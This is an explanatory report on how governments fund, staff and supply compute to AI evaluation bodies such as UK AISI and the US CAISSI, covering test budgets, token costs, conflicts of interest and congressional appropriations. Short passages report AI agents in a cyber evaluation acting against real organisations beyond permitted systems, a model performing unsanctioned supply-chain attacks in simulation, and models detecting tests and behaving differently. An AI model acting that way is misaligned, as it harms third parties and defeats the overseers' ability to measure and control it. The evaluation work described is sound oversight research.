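# How governments fund and equip AI evaluation bodies, and the conflicts of interest that follow

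## What a government AI evaluation body does and what it needs from others

A government AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A dangerous capability might be skill at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are the filters and trained refusals that a developer (a company that trains such models) uses to try to stop people from exploiting those capabilities. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two bodies in November 2023. About a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as well as the first two.

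*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for its evaluation body, gives two reasons for governments to test models that developers already test themselves. Developers' safety work follows no common standard of quality, and tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The second problem is harder to solve. Judging whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work requires knowing what does work, and states keep that secret.

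### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a test of three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluators wanted to know whether a model working alone could break into a company network with decent security.

AISI's testers first needed the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and they ran all three that way, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If a model refuses to attack, the test measures how good its filter is, not what an attacker who got past the filter could do with the model. But with the safeguards off, the scores do not describe the product the public uses. In the United States too, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or no safeguards for testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

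For the task, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for a model to attack. An earlier range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders, and its builders planted the route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Evaluators can't use a range to compare strong models once several can finish it, so UK AISI built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

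The evaluators then ran each model more than once, because a single success could be luck. The standard cap for The Last Ones is 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads or writes) per attempt. The score is mostly based on how far along the route a model got and how many attempts reached the end. When the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. It took five hours, according to the headline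 of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

Evaluation bodies also report their findings to developers, including when a test goes wrong. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began a routine cyber evaluation in which models had to break into three connected simulated environments. The models had live internet access, but several named systems were off limits. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the transfers to AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions by themselves) that had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI later wrote that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Developers receive ordinary findings too. CyberScoop reported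 that OpenAI said its work with the American body had provided insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

UK AISI also informs the government. It tracks how fast models' cyber skills are growing so that officials can prepare. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months the previous November. The National Cyber Security Centre turns such findings into advice for businesses. Constantin reported that after Zero Energy, the Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. UK AISI had no power to order OpenAI to hold the model back.

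Zero Energy ended with a public paper, but not all tests do. By May 2026, the American body had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

### Who can compel a developer and who has to ask

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name fits that order. CAISSI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under what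 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "voluntary agreements", and it cannot make a company submit a model.

UK AISI cannot either. It started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside government. AISI says it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its *AI Security Institute* page on GOV.UK, the government's website, places it in the Cabinet Office.

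The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator that also evaluates models. It sits inside the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act, which binds any company selling AI in the Union. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission demand documents, conduct its own evaluations and fine providers. The Act set August 2026 as the start of those enforcement powers.

Araujo and colleagues think the British and American bodies gained from having no such powers, because they could stay small, move fast and avoid political fights. They add that government status probably helped these bodies negotiate access anyway, since companies that refuse voluntary requests may face legislation. That reading was fair in 2024 but looks weaker after September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic left UK AISI out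 of pre-release testing for the first time early that month. Two weeks later came reports, covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), that the institute would not get new models from either company. Yet three days after that, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on a test it had run before OpenAI released the model. Developers seem to grant access model by model and can stop granting it.

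### The four inputs

To run a test like Zero Energy, an evaluation body needs money, computing power, access to the model and skilled people, which all come from different suppliers.

| Input | What it is for | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries, equipment, bills for compute and model use | The treasury; developers, through fees or gifts |
| Compute | Running the models under test and the simulated networks | Cloud firms; public laboratories with supercomputers; developers, as free model use |
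| Model access | Testing before release and with safeguards off | The developer alone, unless it has published the model |
| Staff | Designing tasks, watching runs, judging results | The civil service; public laboratories and universities; developers, through loans of staff or former employees |

A government can buy compute and a good deal of expertise, but access to an unreleased model can come only from the company being tested, which may refuse to sell it. Released models are an exception. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, for example, and the two bodies published their assessment a week later.

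The amount of compute an evaluation body has can affect its results. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the field appears to be moving. A body that is short of compute may therefore underrate a model, and an attacker with more compute would find the model more capable than its published score suggests.

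Staff are scarce because AI developers want to hire most of the people who can design these tests. The bodies recruited well early on. Araujo and colleagues name Paul Christiano, who pioneered training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, a leading safety researcher, among the first recruits. Governments can also lend their own experts. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group from several agencies, gives feedback on tests. Some expertise comes from industry. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company offers technical expertise and operational experience to both the American and the British body. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications.

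An evaluation body without strong staff has trouble using anything else it gets. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Full access to a model's files does not solve this problem by itself, because somebody still has to notice that the model is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

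### Conflict of interest, dependence and capture

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a judgement, whether or not it does. Even an honest evaluator has a conflict of interest as soon as they buy shares in OpenAI. Dependence means relying on a supplier whose withdrawal would stop the work.

Capture is the oldest of these ideas as a theory of government. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, George Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He reasoned that the state has things an industry wants, such as subsidies and barriers against new competitors. A few firms with a lot at stake will organise to get them, while the many people who bear the cost each lose too little to fight back. In *Regulatory Capture: A Review*, Ernesto Dal Bó (2006) distinguished a broad sense of capture,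 in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The narrow sense fits CAISI and UK AISI badly because they do not regulate anybody. The broad sense applies, and for an evaluation body it means a lasting bias towards the interests of those it oversees.

People often confuse dependence, conflict of interest and capture, but an evaluation body can have any one of them without the other two. Suppose a body rents all its computers from one university that has no stake in any AI company. The body is dependent, because testing would stop if the university ended the lease, but it has no conflict of interest and has not been captured. Now suppose the body has several suppliers, but its chief tester owns shares in a developer. That is a conflict of interest, even if every result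 is sound. Finally, suppose the tester sells the shares, but after ten years of working alongside the same developers, the staff have quietly stopped testing for any risk those developers consider far-fetched. The body has been captured, even though nobody profits and no supplier could shut it down. Selling the shares and having more than one supplier did not prevent this.

Araujo and colleagues take the risk of capture seriously. A body that works closely with companies, on terms that began as the companies' own voluntary commitments, may go easy on them, and a comfortable voluntary arrangement may also weaken support for binding rules. They recommend openness, and they suggest that evaluation bodies stick to research, standards and cooperation while other agencies regulate. This partly answers Stigler, because companies have less to gain from capturing a body that cannot grant subsidies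 or block competitors. But a body without legal powers still depends on its suppliers' willingness to cooperate, and a harsh report could end that cooperation.

### Dependence on the body's own government

An evaluation body depends on its government as well as on companies, and either can withdraw support. The government pays the staff, appoints the head, writes the mission and can rename the body. It may also have views about what the tests should find.

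CAISI's mission shows that an evaluation body can have a conflict of interest without taking money from industry. NIST lists evaluating American and "adversary" systems among the centre's tasks, along with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A slide presentation from NIST (2026) also lists supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy as a focus area. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw in a leading American model makes the centre's other tasks harder.

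The centre's dependence on the government is even clearer. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the successor resigned after a few months. Officials were then told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics quoted in the story fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

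According to the same story, the centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on particular systems had stopped appearing. NIST still lists new guidance under the CAISSI name, including a draft on measuring how much AI help adds to what a person can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. But the recent assessments of named models that NIST features are all of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. That list could reflect a government's preference for reading about its rival's weaknesses or ordinary confidentiality towards American developers, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

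## Estimating the compute and money that testing requires

Most of what an evaluation body spends follows from the tests it plans to run, so a budget can start from the tests. The bill for model use is five numbers multiplied together:

models × tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose a body tests 5 models on 200 short tasks, with ten attempts at each task and 5 million tokens per attempt. That makes 10,000 attempts and 50 billion tokens, which cost $250,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. The body also gives the same models 20 long tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, again with ten attempts each. That adds only 1,000 attempts, but at 100 million tokens each, they use 100 billion tokens and cost $500,000.

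Running ten attempts instead of five makes testers less likely to miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model can finish a hard task one time in ten, it will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time and ten in a row 35% of the time. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at The Last Ones. If UK AISI and CAISI had stopped after five, they would have had an even chance of missing that success.

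With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the body can instead run the model on its own chips and pay by the hour. Running 64 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) for 30 days takes 46,080 GPU-hours, which cost about $138,000 at $3 an hour. That rate is reasonable, since *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do drug research, valued its GPU time at $2.50 an hour.

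Then there are the people. Sixty staff at $250,000 each cost $15 million a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 50 billion tokens at $5 per million | $250,000 |
| Long tasks | 100 billion tokens at $5 per million | $500,000 |
| Open-weight models on own chips | 46,080 GPU-hours at $3 | $138,240 |
| Staff | 60 people at $250,000 | $15,000,000 |
| Total | | $15,888,240 |

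Staff account for 94% of this budget. One round of testing costs $150,000 per model, so even a body that tested 24 models a year would spend $3.6 million on model use, less than a quarter of its wage bill. The table leaves out the ordinary computers that run the simulated networks and the runs that engineers discard while fixing a task. Staff would probably still be the largest cost if these were included.

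An evaluation body that accepts free use of a developer's models risks a conflict of interest to save a fairly small part of its costs. On these numbers, it could afford to pay. The case for accepting free use gets stronger only if a body plans far more testing than estimated here or has far fewer staff.

### What a million tokens costs

A long test often costs much less than $5 per million tokens, although that figure looks too low next to current list prices. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost $8 per million tokens of input (the text a model reads) and $40 per million of output (the text it writes), according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI charges the same for its top public model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

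An agent works in a loop. It sends the model a record of everything that has happened so far and gets back a short reply, such as a command to run. It then adds the result to the record and sends the whole record again. After a few hundred turns, nearly all the tokens it has used are text the model had already read. Developers store, or cache, this text and charge little for rereading it. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cached input at $0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 for Fable 5.2.

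AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 ($0.85 per million tokens) with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Opus 4.6's prices per million tokens as $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. At those prices, a run of that size costs $85 if about 94% of its tokens are cached input, 5% are new input and 0.5% are output. The same mix would cost about $80 with Fable 5.2 and $99 with GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache.

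Without the discount for cached (repeated) text, $5 per million tokens is about right. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Claude Opus 5 used 41 million tokens over 60 episodes and cost $248, or about $6 per million. That is what the tokens would cost at $5 per million for input and $25 per million for output, with no cache discount. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $4.40 per million in the same tests.

Estimates can also be too high. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* first put the cost of one 100-million-token attempt by Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500, which Crosley later corrected. The figure priced every token at the output rate of $125 per million, although input tokens cost $25 per million. The same mistake with Fable 5.2 would put the cost of the 150 billion tokens in the table at $6 million, but at $0.85 per million they cost $127,500. The price assumption can change an estimate almost fiftyfold, so a body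 should run a few trial attempts and check the invoice before it asks a treasury for money.

Evaluators also cannot tell from a price list which of two models will be cheaper to test. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for uncached input, but less for output and cached input. When CAISI compared the two in May 2026 on tasks that both solved, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

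### Token budgets in published evaluations

UK AISI's tests of single cyber skills are cheap. Its comparison of open and closed models used 70 tasks, with five attempts per task and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That allows at most 875 million tokens per model, or about $740 at $0.85 per million. Ten runs at The Last Ones allow a billion tokens and cost about $850. Raising the cap raises the cost. Five attempts at each of the institute's full set of 96 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 24 billion tokens and cost about $20,000 per model.

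Most runs end well before they reach the token cap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular limits the number of turns instead. Its runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and nearly $100 on a few.

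Research into the tests themselves can use more tokens than a routine evaluation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from UK AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, five with feedback on whether the answer was right and five without. If every attempt had reached its token limit, the study would have used 329 billion tokens, more than twice the illustrative budget. It used fewer because an attempt stopped once the model knew it had succeeded or began repeating the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, only 8% of the attempts without feedback reached the limit.

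CAISI, the American body, counts tokens differently. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published before the centre became CAISSI, uses "weighted tokens", the sum of all output tokens, 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, repeats included. CAISI capped attempts at a million weighted tokens on two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of rewriting programs in another programming language. For an agent with the mix of tokens worked out above, that is about 27 million ordinary tokens, so the American cap falls between UK AISI's 2.5 million and 50 million, although its stated figure is the lowest of the three. CAISI used half that cap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and wrote that its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of the token budget.

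Academic groups work with smaller sums. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified and about $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it. Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it covers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that an average attempt by GPT-6 Astra on a robot-control benchmark costs $27. A university team repeating such tests dozens of times would soon run out of money, but these amounts are small for a government body with a wage bill in the millions.

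### How the token budget changes the result

On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of the tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In an earlier study of seven models on two cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

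AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones range until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could take over the range's network.

UK AISI measures progress in cyber skills by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models it tested, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was roughly 60% steeper at the higher budget. The institute used the 2.5-million-token budget for its estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months.

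UK AISI knows that its 2.5-million-token cap understates what models can do, but keeps it because without a cap, models succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A fixed cap also lets evaluators compare a new model with an old one without retesting the old one. An evaluation body therefore needs money both for cheap runs under a fixed cap, to follow the trend, and for expensive runs, to find out what a model can do at its best.

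Extra tokens do not help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues compared the token budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Usual budget per attempt | Raised to | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
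| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages combine models with very different results, and the mathematics result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budget was already large. When AISI measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million instead, performance on those benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, models barely improved even with 600 times the usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and help little where feedback is weak or missing.

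If that is right, a body that is short of compute will understate cyber risks most. Advice on making a biological weapon may be more like the medical case, because laboratory results come back slowly and a model cannot test its advice by itself. None of these experiments measured that, so a body would have to measure it itself.

There is also evidence that spending more compute on a test eventually stops raising scores. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period it examines. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but on a benchmark for cyber defenders, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some rivals. These findings are compatible with UK AISI's,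 since scores that were still rising when testing stopped could level off later. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues looked at on UK AISI's hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

To check whether a token cap is high enough, McFadyen and colleagues take the score at the cap, subtract the score at half the cap, and divide by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2). This gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If it is below one percentage point, they call the remaining growth weak. For example, a model that solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator has stopped too early.

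Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is tiny because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as hopeless runs continue. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the lowest point to avoid overspending. That point is a good guide to what a cost-conscious criminal could do, but an attacker with a government's money would keep spending past it. For a dangerous capability, the check on remaining growth is safer.

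Evaluators cannot avoid the expense by replacing one long attempt with many short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. But on SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than three points, and only when the total was close to the cap. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse than with a single long attempt.

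### Falling prices and longer tasks

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate, made for the research group Epoch AI, is based on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in the less than 18 months after January 2025, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

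An evaluation body gets only part of this benefit. The 13-fold fall comes largely from switching to newer, smaller models that do the same job, but an evaluator has to test the strongest model at whatever its developer charges. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25 per million tokens when Anthropic released it in February 2026, and Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. Anthropic did cut the price of cached tokens by 75% with Fable 5.1, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*. Chip costs are falling more slowly, with AI chip performance per dollar growing by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

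The tests are also getting longer. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. If the length of the tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year, and the tokens needed for one attempt grow 3.5 to 6 times. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which a model rebuilds existing software from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. If the 20 long tasks in the illustrative budget needed that many, they would cost $5 million per round instead of $500,000.

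Developers also release models often. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released or provided for testing between April 2025 and April 2026. Testing before release can add to the count because a developer may supply more than one version of a model. UK AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview.

Running last year's tests on a cheap new model will therefore cost very little, while testing the strongest models will probably cost more each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar split in academic work, where the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed about level but the price for some models had risen to thousands of dollars.

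Falling prices are also a reason to spend more on a test than an attacker could afford today. Suppose an attack takes $8,500 worth of tokens. If the 13-fold yearly fall in prices held for hacking, which Roodman's benchmarks do not cover, the same attack would cost about $650 a year later. An evaluator who pays the $8,500 now would give defenders a year to prepare before the price falls that far.

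### Which work needs the body's own chips

For most tests of closed models (those whose files the developer keeps private), an evaluation body needs no AI chips of its own. It sends questions to the developer's computers, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and pays for the tokens. CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way.

CAISI instead downloaded the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, with recent Nvidia GPUs. It warned that tests run through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A wrong setting can make a self-hosted model look weaker than it is, so CAISI first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

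Evaluators who do not control a model's hosting may be unable to run all their tests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had released the model's files, and because of how it was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than for other models.

Some evaluation work requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An evaluator might fine-tune a model, training it further on new examples, to see how easily someone could remove its refusals. Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model, which could help reveal whether it has recognised a test. AISI writes that some of its Model Transparency team's work needs access to weights. With an open-weight model, a body can do both kinds of work on chips that it rents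 from a cloud company or borrows from a public supercomputer. With a closed model, the developer must hand over the weights or agree to run the work itself, however many chips the body has.

Secret tests are a harder case because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, which makes the scores much less meaningful. Secrecy may already have affected the assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's own selection, which included non-public tests.

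An evaluator can keep its test questions secret by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but testing a closed model means sending every question to a computer that somebody else controls. CAISI ran PortBench, its private programming benchmark, on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the benchmark stays secret only if those services do not keep or share what customers send. That risk may be acceptable for a programming test. If the questions were based on classified knowledge of nerve agents, a government would want to run the model on machines it controls, and it would need the developer's permission to do so.

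## Paying for evaluation from the public budget

The illustrative budget in the previous section was $15.9 million for 60 staff and one round of tests on five models. Congress allowed the American body up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. At $250,000 a person, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for tokens or chips.

When a government funds AI testing from taxes, developers cannot cut the testers' budget over a result they dislike. But politicians control that budget, and they usually also want a thriving AI industry at home.

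### How Congress sets the American budget

The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending deal, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for the centre, which tests advanced models. Because Congress set a maximum for the centre but no minimum, NIST could have spent less on it and still followed the instructions. It seems to have spent at least $10 million, since *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's level at $11.0 million. The centre can also borrow experts from the rest of NIST and from other agencies, so its own budget somewhat understates the resources that go into a test.

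Public money takes a long time to reach NIST. The agency sends a request to the Commerce Department, which passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's budget. The president sends that budget to Congress, where House and Senate committees write separate versions that the two chambers must reconcile. After the president signs the final version, the executive branch still reviews NIST's plan for spending the money.

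When Gates and Szakal presented their figures in June 2026, NIST already had to prepare its budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The number of tokens needed for one attempt at a long test grows by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year, according to the estimate in the previous section. If that continues, an attempt will need five to ten times as many tokens in October 2027 as in June 2026. Officials can't know the exact increase in advance, so a sensible request would include a reserve for it.

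Congress often passes spending laws late as well. President Trump signed the 2026 spending law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The fiscal year had begun almost four months earlier.

The 2027 budget was still unsettled in early December. Trump had asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28.0 million, two and a half times its 2026 level. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding the local projects that members of Congress add to its budget. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered the centre up to $15 million, from which NIST would also have to fund a grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying where they are. The committee did not say how much the grants should cost. If they cost $5 million, the centre would have no more for testing than it had in 2026.

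Senators published their version of the bill on 12 November after a long delay (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for CAISSI.

In the meantime, the centre is funded by a stopgap law, which generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending. That law expires on 11 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), drafted on 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. The amendment includes full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department. If it becomes law, the centre will probably spend nearly half of fiscal 2027 on its 2026 budget, regardless of the president's request.

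An appropriation does not guarantee that the money gets spent, either. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that without stronger protective language, the administration could delay or redirect money meant for science agencies. The foundation is an advocacy group, and its warning covers research agencies in general. But money is easier to withhold from a small centre whose funding has a maximum and no minimum than from most agencies.

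### The bills that would authorise more

Congress uses an authorisation to set up a programme and limit its funding, and a separate appropriation to provide the money. Most of the large figures people quote for CAISI are authorisations.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin,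 also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

Three weeks earlier, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the Great American AI Act draft, a broader bill that would also put the centre into law and let it charge fees. The draft reportedly authorises $100 million a year. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports the bill, on his work to get the centre more money through the 2027 appropriations. Appropriations determine how much the centre actually receives, so if Congress authorised $100 million and appropriated $15 million, CAISSI would have $15 million.

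The illustrative budget shows roughly what each sum could buy. The House committee's $15 million would pay only for 60 salaries, even before the chip grants. The president's $28 million would pay the same staff and leave $13 million, enough for about 14 rounds of tests on five models. With $100 million, the centre could afford several times as many staff and long tests that need a billion tokens per attempt. Obernolte is right that the correct number is uncertain, but the centre would reduce that uncertainty by publishing how many models it expects to test, how long the tests are and how many people it needs to run them.

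### What other governments pay

ABC News puts UK AISI's annual budget at around $80 million (£59 million), about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The British government gave the original taskforce £100 million in 2023. When it launched the institute that November, it promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

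The Treasury sets British departments' budgets for several years at a time, and ministers then divide the money within their departments. UK AISI can therefore plan further ahead than CAISI and does not face a possible shutdown every autumn. But a minister decides how much it gets, with less public debate than there is over an American agency's budget.

Canada and Singapore announced totals covering several years, which look misleadingly large beside yearly budgets. In 2024, Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million, and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. The centre also works on other technologies, such as ways to analyse data without exposing it, so not all of the money is for AI testing.

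| Body or proposal | Per year | Multi-year total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | – | In force |
| CAISSI, president's request for 2027 | $28 million | – | Request |
| CAISSI, House committee's 2027 bill | Up to $15 million, including chip grants | – | Not law |
| CAISSI, House Science bill | $20 million | $120 million over six years | Authorisation, not law |
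| CAISSI, Obernolte's amendment | $100 million | $600 million over six years | Withdrawn |
| CAISSI, Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, reportedly | – | Discussion draft |
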